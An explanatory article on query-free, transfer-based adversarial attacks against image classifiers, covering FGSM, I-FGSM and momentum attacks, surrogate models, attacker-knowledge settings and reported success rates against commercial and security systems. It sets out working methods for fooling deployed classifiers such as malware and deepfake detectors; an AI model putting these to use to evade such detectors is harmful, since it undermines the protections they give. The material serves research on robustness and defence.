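# Black-box adversarial attacks without queries: momentum, ensembles and the missing guarantee

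## What is an attack that never queries its target?

A black-box adversarial attack without queries is an attempt to make a machine-learning classifier err when the attacker can neither look inside it nor try inputs on it beforehand. The attacker alters an input until a different model, to which they have full access, misclassifies it. They then submit the altered input to the target classifier. The error often carries over, which researchers call transfer. They have studied transfer mostly on image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice.

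In a much reproduced example of how faint the change can be, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier that had labelled the original correctly, labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues had access to GoogLeNet's parameters, which an attacker without queries does not have.

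### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, each usually an integer from 0 to 255. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. A final step called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

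Training adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class: J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where x is the image and y its true label. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

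An attacker raises the loss by adjusting the image, whereas training lowers it by adjusting the parameters. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y). It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train the network, computes this gradient in a single backward pass. But it requires the parameters, so an attacker without access to them cannot compute the gradient directly.

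An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write the search for one as a maximisation under a constraint:

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x^*, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here x* is the altered image, the expression on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation limit. The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. The attack therefore uses the loss, which changes smoothly, as a substitute.

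Much of the work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, uses ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel value of 100 may then end up anywhere from 84 to 116, a change of at most 6.3% of the full range, and all 150,528 values may change by that much at once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to ε ≤ 16 because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. At much larger limits the simplest attack destroys the picture, so a wrong label means little. Some papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the same limit as 16/255. Early experiments on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, often allowed 0.25 or 0.3 on that scale, four to five times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by noting that a digit is essentially ink or no ink and stays readable, but success rates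 on MNIST and ImageNet are still not comparable.

### Access to the target

The target model is the model the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the target's outputs and uses them to adjust the inputs they send. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark, splits query attacks into score-based attacks, which use the logits, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. It classes attacks that rely on transfer alone as another kind of black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't interact with the target before the final submission.

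Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define a black-box attack as one where the attacker can only observe the target's outputs. This describes a query attack and excludes an attacker who never queries the target. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) avoids this confusion by calling the query-free setting "non-interactive black-box", or NoBox. The next section gives its exact assumptions.

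The procedure itself has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate model, that is, a model for the same task whose parameters the attacker holds. It may be a published network or one that the attacker trains.
2. Craft an adversarial example on the surrogate with any white-box method.
3. Submit the result to the target, once.

Kurakin and colleagues altered a photograph of a washing machine to fool a phone's image-recognition app, without access to the app's model. They printed the original and several altered versions, then pointed the phone's camera at the prints. The app recognised the original as a washer and misclassified the altered versions. Kurakin and colleagues offered this as an illustration and ran no detailed experiments on how often physical examples transfer.

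### FGSM and I-FGSM

Step two usually starts from one of two formulas. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if the entry is zero. So wherever the gradient is nonzero, FGSM shifts the pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

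The sign step ignores the size of the gradient entries because the constraint limits the change to each pixel value separately. Close to x the loss is roughly linear, so a small change to the image alters the loss by the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. The loss therefore rises most when every pixel value changes by the full amount allowed, in the direction of its entry's sign, however small the entry is. A step along the raw gradient would use the full allowance only for the pixel value with the largest entry and leave most of it unused elsewhere. With n pixel values and gradient entries of average size m, the sign step raises the loss by about ε × m × n. Since ε is fixed while n grows with the size of the image, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the loss, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explained the existence of adversarial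 examples.

The linear picture holds only near the starting point. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM:

$$x^*_0 = x, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\big) \Big\}$$

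The counter t numbers the steps and α is the step size. Clip moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and took 20 steps for ε = 16. Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6, just enough to reach the limit.

Kurakin and colleagues tested both methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with full access to a network called Inception v3. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limits they tried, and the iterative method reduced it further for every ε below 48. An attacker without access to the target uses the same formulas, except that J is now the surrogate's loss. Most of the later techniques, such as momentum (a running memory of earlier gradients), modify the I-FGSM formula above.

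### Goals and success rates

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, so that f(x*) ≠ y, where f(x*) is the model's label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label y*, so that f(x*) = y*. To get the targeted version of I-FGSM, the attacker replaces y with y* and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for the chosen class. Many ImageNet classes are similar, and Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also tested an attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

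Researchers measure an untargeted attack by its success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. For a set A of examples, Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x^*_i \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^*_i) \neq y_i\big)$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the corresponding condition is that the target gives the chosen label. By custom the set A contains every image that the method produces, failures included, and all of them keep the name adversarial example.

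The formula also counts images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, unless the experimenters remove them first. A success rate therefore means little without the target's error rate on clean images, or on images with random noise of similar size.

### How researchers found transfer

Attacking a surrogate model is a slightly older idea than the term "adversarial example". In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. One of their attackers knew the type of classifier and the features it used, but neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collected similar data, trained a surrogate on it and followed the surrogate's gradient. Biggio and colleagues recognised that the surrogate is a poor guide to the target where data are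 sparse, and that the attacker "cannot be confident" that a sample will evade detection there. To address this, they steered the attack towards regions with many legitimate files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a slower optimisation method that looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and they expected the exact change to be specific to one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. The examples crafted on one network fooled that network every time. They also transferred to the other two: the network of different size trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of them, and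 the network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of similar strength gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%.

The effect across training sets was small at first, but it grew sharply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. The two rates became 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates under 3%. An example that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary often fails on another model, but often works when pushed further in the same direction.

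In another of the paper's experiments, a heavily regularised linear classifier (one whose training kept its weights very small) misclassified 22.7% of the examples crafted on a similar model. This is not evidence of transfer, because the classifier also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models often agree on the wrong answer. They crafted adversarial MNIST examples on a deep network and gave them to a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models erred, the softmax classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network in 84.6% of cases, far more often than random mistakes would match.

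Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) then used transfer to attack a remote system in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They had neither the target's parameters nor a large training set, so they used queries to train the surrogate. They used the target to label a handful of images and trained a first surrogate on those labels. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction in which the surrogate's output changed quickly, used the target to label the new images, and trained again. Each round doubled the set. Against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST images produced examples that the target misclassified 84.24% of the time. The rate was 78.72% for a surrogate that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, a set that grew to 6,400 images. That second surrogate classified only 67%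 of ordinary digits correctly, so a surrogate can be useful without being a good classifier. Both misclassification rates were measured on MNIST at the generous limit of 0.3. The paper uses "success rate" only for the surrogate's error rate and calls the target's error rate "transferability", which can mislead readers used to later work.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reduced the number of queries to 800, with misclassification rates of 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. They also found that transfer between different kinds of model was very uneven. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which model the examples were crafted on, while a deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Part of the spread arose because the changes crafted on decision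 trees were only about a tenth as large as the others.

Queries can cost an attacker money, and a large number of them is easy to notice. Dong and colleagues objected that training a surrogate this way takes the target's full confidence scores and a tremendous number of queries, which they thought impractical for ImageNet. The point about confidence scores does not apply to the MetaMind attack, which used only labels. The point about the number of queries is stronger, because an ImageNet photograph has nearly two hundred times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit, and ImageNet has a thousand classes instead of ten. Dong and colleagues set out to attack "without querying", and much of the later literature has followed them.

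That literature relies on a phenomenon that researchers observed before they could explain it. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their mathematical analysis did not attempt to explain why the examples carry over. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task end up with similar, roughly linear behaviour, but conceded that this did not explain every shared mistake.

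Transfer is also never certain. When Dong and colleagues generated I-FGSM examples on Inception v3, that network misclassified 100% of them, and the closely related Inception v4 misclassified 22.8%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM examples fooled the surrogate, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. An attacker who sends no queries cannot find out whether a given image will fool the target before using it in the actual attack.

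## What does the attacker know, and what is ruled out?

An attacker who sends no queries may still know the target's architecture, how its owner trained it, or even the exact images in its training set. Papers on query-free attacks differ in which of these they assume, and often leave the assumption unstated. An attack that works with one kind of knowledge can fail without it.

### Three definitions

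Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write the target model h as the output of a randomised training procedure:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{train}(\mathcal{H}, X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}, r)$$

Here 𝓗 is the architecture, which they identify with the set of all models that share it. X and Y are the training images and their labels, and r stands for the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights. A white-box attacker knows everything in this formula. The "non-interactive black-box" attacker knows only the training procedure and the architecture, and can draw fresh examples from the training distribution. This attacker never learns r or h and sends no queries. The attacker can therefore train a model with the same architecture and procedure as the target, but can't reproduce the target itself.

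Tramèr and colleagues were testing defences, so the definition lets the attacker know the target's training procedure, including any adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. The attacker doesn't have to copy the target's architecture. In their experiments the surrogate always had a different architecture, which they found made attacks on adversarially trained targets stronger.

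The NoBox definition in *Adversarial Example Games* is more flexible. The attacker knows a hypothesis class 𝓕 that contains the target, has a reference dataset similar to the target's training data, and can train a representative surrogate classifier from 𝓕. The smaller 𝓕 is, the more the attacker knows. If 𝓕 contains only the target, the attacker has full knowledge, but 𝓕 could contain every network of the DenseNet type, a family broad enough to represent ordinary convolutional networks. Knowing facts about the training method shrinks 𝓕, and so does having the reference dataset, since the attacker can discard any model that classifies it badly. Any remaining member of 𝓕 could be the target, so the attacker needs examples that fool all of them. A later section describes the game that the paper builds on this idea.

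*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) gives the attacker much less. The attacker can't query the target model, doesn't know its architecture, and has neither its training data nor a model that someone else has trained on that data. They have only a small number of images from the same problem domain, at most 20 in the main experiments. Some later papers treat this "no-box" setting and the similarly named "NoBox" setting as one, but only the NoBox attacker can train an ordinary classifier.

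| What the attacker has | Tramèr and colleagues | *Adversarial Example Games* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's parameters | No | No | No |
| Queries to the target | No | No | No |
| Target's architecture | Yes | A class of models that includes the target | No |
| Target's training procedure | Yes | Only as far as it narrows that class | No |
| Data | Fresh samples from the target's data distribution | A reference dataset similar to the training data | Up to 20 images from the same domain |

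### Four axes

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what their attackers know. They used four axes:

1. **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the target before the final submission.
2. **Feedback:** what a query returns, which may be only the label, the scores of the top few classes, or all the scores.
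3. **Quality of auxiliary data:** how far the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data, in images and in labels. The overlap may be complete, partial or absent.
4. **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

Query-free attackers get no feedback, so they differ only on the two data axes, quality and quantity. Suya and colleagues judge overlap by distribution, so new photographs from the same source as the training set count as complete overlap. By that standard, the attackers in Tramèr and colleagues and in *Adversarial Example Games* typically have plenty of high-quality data. The attacker in Li and colleagues has very little data, but in the ImageNet experiments that data is still high-quality because it comes from ImageNet's own validation set.

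Most query-free attacks in the survey assume complete overlap. Suya and colleagues found none that assumed plenty of data with partial or no overlap, although they consider that setting perhaps the most relevant in practice. For example, someone attacking a private medical classifier can download millions of ordinary photographs but probably can't sample from the hospital's records.

### When an attacker really has no queries

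Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants a program to get past the classifier on a victim's machine but can't test it against that classifier first, because communication runs in only one direction. Tramèr and colleagues mention a self-driving car, where the model is one part of a larger system and outsiders may be unable to send it inputs directly. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar attacker, who knows which features of network traffic the classifier uses but can't probe the deployed model.

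The no-query setting is much less realistic when the attacker can obtain a copy of the system. Suya and colleagues point out that attackers can query a model without limit if it runs on their own hardware, even if encryption hides its parameters. For example, a malware author who can buy the same security product as the victim can query it this way.

The usual data assumptions are also harder to defend in security settings. Good pretrained image models are easy to download, but Suya and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other domains, especially security-critical ones. Where it doesn't, it is realistic to assume that the attacker cannot query the target, but not that they have a good surrogate model.

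### Assumptions that experiments leave unstated

In most experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) listed 18 attack techniques, including I-FGSM and its momentum version MI-FGSM, and found that researchers had tested nearly all of them between models with the same training data and labels. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers are slightly stronger than their definition allows, because these attackers use the target's training set.

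A network's weaknesses depend partly on its training data. Jalwana and colleagues argue that two models trained well on the same data end up with similar internal representations, even if their parameters differ, and that this helps explain why attacks transfer. If so, an experiment on two ImageNet models measures how well an attack transfers between architectures, but gives little evidence of how well it would work against a target trained on private data.

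Public pretrained models give an attacker the same advantage less visibly. An attacker who downloads an ImageNet classifier needs no images of their own to train a surrogate, but the classifier's parameters were learned from 1.2 million images, which may be the same images the target was trained on. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attack by the data used to train the pretrained model.

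Researchers can also use the target's outputs to tune an attack, even if they make each adversarial example without queries. For example, they might try several step sizes, measure each on the test targets and report the best. A real attacker without query access would have to guess the step size. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, explicitly rules out such tuning. The target plays no part in tuning the attack or selecting the final image, and the researchers test on it only once, after everything is fixed.

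When the target is a system with several parts, the attacker may know some parts but not others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies, among other things, purifiers, which are networks that clean an image before a classifier sees it. The attacker has no access to the target's parameters, but the experiments deliberately use the same classifier behind the purifier in both the surrogate and the target. This is a sensible way to test whether purifiers share weaknesses, but the resulting success rates are for an attacker who already has an exact copy of the target's classifier.

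### Surrogates trained on images from the web

Jalwana and colleagues tried to do without the shared dataset. They wrote a program that collected about two million images for the ImageNet class names from services such as Flickr and Google's image search. For the experiment, they picked 25 classes and removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which cut the data by about a quarter. They trained surrogates on roughly 1,000 images per class. Some of these surrogates were binary and only classified images as belonging to one class or not, such as "gorilla" or "police van".

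They replaced I-FGSM with a generator, a network that learns to produce the alteration directly. They trained it against the binary surrogates and tested its alterations on the standard ImageNet classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 10.66% to 20.51% on average, depending on the version of the generator.

These drops are modest, so an attack can transfer without a shared dataset. We can't tell from them how much of the usual success comes from shared data, because the surrogates also had fewer classes than the targets and the attack differed in kind from I-FGSM. Jalwana and colleagues also searched for ImageNet's own class names, so their data were closer to the target's than many real attackers' data would be.

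### Surrogates trained on 20 images

Li and colleagues faced a more basic problem because a normal classifier trained on 20 images memorises them and learns almost nothing useful. Examples crafted on it rarely transfer. They used auto-encoders instead, in which an encoder converts an image into a compact code and a decoder converts the code back into an image. An auto-encoder overfits less, but learning only to copy its input doesn't require it to distinguish between classes.

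They solved this by changing what the decoder has to draw. In a prototypical auto-encoder, the researchers take images from two classes and pick one image from each as that class's prototype. The network must then output the prototype of the correct class, whichever image it receives. With n training images xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big\| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)} \big\|^2$$

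where x with the superscript yᵢ is the prototype of that image's class. If the classes are cats and lorries, every cat photograph has to become the same cat and every lorry the same lorry. The network can only manage this by learning features that separate the two.

An auto-encoder has no class probabilities for an attack to reduce, so Li and colleagues built some from distances:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lambda \| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) - x^{(y)} \|^2\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\big(-\lambda \| \mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) - x^{(j)} \|^2\big)}$$

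The constant λ sets the scale, and they used λ = 1. The closer the output is to a class's prototype, the higher that class's probability. The attack maximises −log p(y | x), which pushes the output away from the correct prototype and towards the wrong one. It runs I-FGSM for 200 steps, then ILA for 100 steps to strengthen the alteration's effect on the encoder's output. The procedure is slow because the attacker trains a small surrogate for the image they want to alter.

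Li and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on eight classifiers. They measured the classifiers' remaining accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The perturbation limit was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, well above the usual 16.

| Surrogate | Training images | Mean accuracy of the eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 20 | 81.29% |
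| Auto-encoder that copies its input | 20 | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder that reassembles shuffled images | 20 | 46.04% |
| Auto-encoder that turns rotated images upright | 20 | 45.35% |
| Prototypical auto-encoder | 20 | 33.94% |
| Prototypical auto-encoder, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.26% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.26% |

The version with 20 decoders, each with its own pair of prototypes, beat the pretrained network on seven of the eight targets. This is surprising for 20 images, but the comparison favours the auto-encoders because Li and colleagues attacked the pretrained network with plain I-FGSM but added ILA for the auto-encoders. Some of the advantage may come from the attack method rather than the surrogate.

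They also tested Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system, using surrogates that each learned from ten face images of two people. At a limit of 0.1, these small surrogates cut the system's accuracy from 100% to 15.40%, compared with 14.29% for ArcFace, a face-recognition model pretrained on millions of faces. At a limit of 0.08, accuracy was 33.67% with the small surrogates and 21.85% with ArcFace. The small surrogates therefore came close to ArcFace only when the attacker could change the picture quite a lot.

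### Attacking the first layer

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the ordinary classifier but attacked only its first layers. They built on evidence that these layers, which respond to simple patterns, are much the same whether the network is trained on a few images or on millions. The later layers, which need far more data, are the ones that mislead an attacker with a poor surrogate.

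In one attack, the attacker trains a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one per class. The attacker then picks a guide image from a different class than the photograph to be altered, and changes the photograph until the network's first layer produces similar outputs for both.

Even the first layer differs somewhat from the target's, and Sun and colleagues deal with this using an identity from linear algebra. If w is the first layer's weights and A describes the unknown error in them, then

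$$(w + wA)\,x = w\,(x + Ax)$$

An error in the weights therefore has the same effect as a small change to the input. The attacker doesn't know A, but can look for the input change that would harm the attack most and craft an example that still works despite it:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\|\Delta_s\|, \|\Delta_g\| \le \tau} \; d\big(\varphi(x_g + \Delta_g), \, \varphi(x' + \Delta_s)\big)$$

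Here φ is the output of the first layer, x_g is the guide image and d measures the distance between two outputs. The two Δ terms are the harmful changes, and τ limits their size.

Sun and colleagues tested 1,000 examples on seven ImageNet classifiers, again with a limit of 0.1. The targets' mean accuracy on unaltered images was 66.99%. With PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, an attack on the output of the small surrogate reduced mean accuracy only to 50.31%. An attack on the first layer reduced it to 26.69%, and adding the correction for errors in the weights reduced it to 17.37%. A surrogate trained on all of ImageNet gave 14.25%. A surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled images gave 18.08%, so labels made little difference.

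The paper's summary reports that having so little data puts an attacker about three percentage points behind, which is correct for PGD. When both attackers also randomly resize and pad the image during the attack (covered in a later section), the figures are 17.68% and 9.74%, a gap of about eight points. An attacker with the full dataset therefore gains more from better methods.

Sun and colleagues also report that their attack clearly beats the auto-encoders of Li and colleagues, with a mean accuracy of 17.37% against 29.29%. This comparison is weak. The accuracies listed for the auto-encoders are almost identical to those Li and colleagues published, which suggests that Sun and colleagues copied them instead of running the attack on their own test images. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' work also had 1,000 images to learn from, while each auto-encoder had 20.

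### Models with no labels in common

A targeted attack normally raises the surrogate's probability for the chosen wrong label, which is impossible if the surrogate doesn't have that label. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues instead use a proxy, a class that the surrogate does have and that the target model tends to confuse with the desired one. To make the target model output "snake", for instance, the attacker gives the image the features of a lizard.

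Two tests used ImageNet classes combined into 30 broad groups, such as "big cat" and "small vehicle". In each test, the surrogates were trained on 15 groups and six target networks on the other 15. The two halves had related groups in the first test, with some dogs, cats and vehicles in each, and less in common in the second. The perturbation limit was the usual 16/255, and the target classified every image correctly before the attack.

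Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of imitating the proxy class. The first uses the momentum method, explained in the next section, to raise the surrogate's final score for that class. The second, called FDA, makes the responses of the surrogate's intermediate layers resemble their responses to the proxy class and differ from their responses to the original image.

| Label the attacker wants | Proxy class | Targeted success, final score | Targeted success, FDA |
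|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (either of two dog groups) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Large vehicle (second test) | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Spider (second test) | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |

FDA was usually far better, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a surrogate's features transfer better than its final decisions when the surrogate was trained on different data. A good proxy was essential but didn't ensure success. Boats barely worked as a proxy, even though the targets often labelled them as large vehicles.

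In a harder test, the surrogates were trained on ImageNet and the targets on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Among pairs of classes with different labels, the attack worked best with "mountain tent" and "campsite". Imitating a mountain tent made the targets predict "campsite" 59.5% of the time, while imitating a geyser produced "hot spring" 6.6% of the time.

Inkawhich and colleagues note that the best targeted rates between ordinary ImageNet models were about 50%, but their first two tests had only 15 possible labels instead of 1,000, and they chose the most promising pairs in advance. The attack also isn't strictly free of queries, because they found good proxies by running clean images through a target model and recording the labels. They argue that an attacker could often guess the pairs, since most are intuitive, but they didn't test an attack based on guesses.

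### How much knowledge changes the result

Researchers in other fields have adopted these settings unevenly. *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack on text classifiers, is strict. It trains its surrogate on different data from the target's and allows the attacker a single attempt with one altered sentence. The study of network-traffic classifiers assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the targets' architecture, but it trained its main surrogate on the same portion of a public dataset as the targets.

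*TransferBreaker* (2026) measures more directly how much an attacker's knowledge matters. It tests a defence for speech-recognition models that a company has adapted with private data, and compares it with standard adversarial training by the share of words the model got wrong under attack. Against attackers who had only the general base model, the error rate was 27.8% with the defence and 42.8% with standard training. Against attackers who also knew the defence procedure and adapted to it, the rates were 43.1% and 45.0%. The defence's advantage shrank from 15 percentage points to about two, although neither group of attackers had access to the target's parameters.

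## Why did momentum make attacks transfer better?

I-FGSM is a stronger attack than FGSM when the attacker can see the target's gradients, so one might expect its examples to transfer better too. They usually transfer worse. Dong and colleagues showed this in the paper that added momentum to these attacks. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their test networks classified correctly. The perturbation limit was 16, and the iterative attacks took ten steps. These are the success rates of untargeted examples that they crafted on Inception v3:

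| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, kept I-FGSM's perfect score on the surrogate and more than doubled its success rate on the other networks.

Dong and colleagues also used the other three networks as surrogates, which gives twelve pairs of surrogate and target. FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in ten of them. In the other two, the target was Inception v3 and I-FGSM had the higher success rate, with 35.8% against FGSM's 32.7% in one pair and 37.8% against 32.6% in the other. MI-FGSM beat both attacks in all twelve pairs, but against three adversarially trained networks its success rate never exceeded 26.1% with a single surrogate.

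Dong and colleagues describe the problem in terms borrowed from network training. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it takes one long step on the assumption that the loss is linear all the way to the limit. At ε = 16 that assumption is often false, so FGSM fails on more than a quarter of the images even with full access. I-FGSM "overfits" the surrogate because it recomputes the gradient at every step and follows features of the loss that other networks may not share.

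### How MI-FGSM works

MI-FGSM starts from the original image with an empty memory, g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \varepsilon / T$$

The fraction in the first line is the current gradient divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. I-FGSM doesn't need this division because the sign function discards the gradient's size. In a running sum the size matters, and Dong and colleagues noticed that it varied between steps. The cross-entropy loss would be expected to cause some variation, because its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. That size rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the probability falls from 99% to 1%. Without the division, gradients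 from late in the attack, when the surrogate is already fooled, could outweigh the earlier ones.

The decay factor μ is the fraction of the running sum g kept at each step. If μ = 0, none of it is kept and the attack is I-FGSM. If μ = 1, g is the plain sum of all the normalised gradients. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has an eighth of the weight of a new one.

Values of μ above 1 give old gradients more weight than new ones. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has a weight of 512, while the other nine have a combined weight of 511. When μ is large enough, every step repeats the signs of the first gradient and the attack becomes FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore ranges from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to FGSM at very large μ.

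The second line moves each pixel value by ε/T in the direction given by the sign of the accumulated gradient. The T steps can't add up to more than ε, so the attack stays within the limit without clipping. With momentum, the attacker still computes one gradient per step and only has to store one extra array the size of the image.

Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 to speed up gradient methods in optimisation. Dong and colleagues cite evidence from that field that it helps a search get through narrow valleys and past poor local optima. They then won both attack tracks of a contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The contest's report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), says the momentum term greatly improved transfer. But the winning entries also attacked several surrogates at once, so the win doesn't show how much momentum helped by itself.

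### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the attack takes three steps, and μ = 1. The gradients below are invented, and both methods use the same ones. In a real attack, each gradient depends on the previous steps, so the two methods' gradients would soon differ.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves by | Accumulated sum | MI-FGSM moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+ε/3, +ε/3) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+ε/3, +ε/3) |
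| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+ε/3, −ε/3) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+ε/3, +ε/3) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+ε/3, +ε/3) | (1.9, 0.5) | (+ε/3, +ε/3) |
| Total | | (ε, ε/3) | | (ε, ε) |

The attacks differ only at step 2, where the gradient for the second pixel value turns negative. I-FGSM follows the new sign and undoes its first step for that value. MI-FGSM adds −0.3 to the 0.4 it has accumulated, and because the sum of 0.1 is still positive, it steps in the same direction as before.

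Dong and colleagues offer two explanations of why this helps, and the main one concerns the attack's direction. Networks trained for the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries around an image. A surrogate may have small pockets near the image where it makes mistakes that other networks don't. Such a pocket is a poor local maximum for the attack because the loss there is high only on the surrogate. I-FGSM can get stuck in one because it always follows the latest gradient. With momentum, the other gradients outweigh a single odd one, such as the one in step 2, so the attack is more likely to avoid the pocket.

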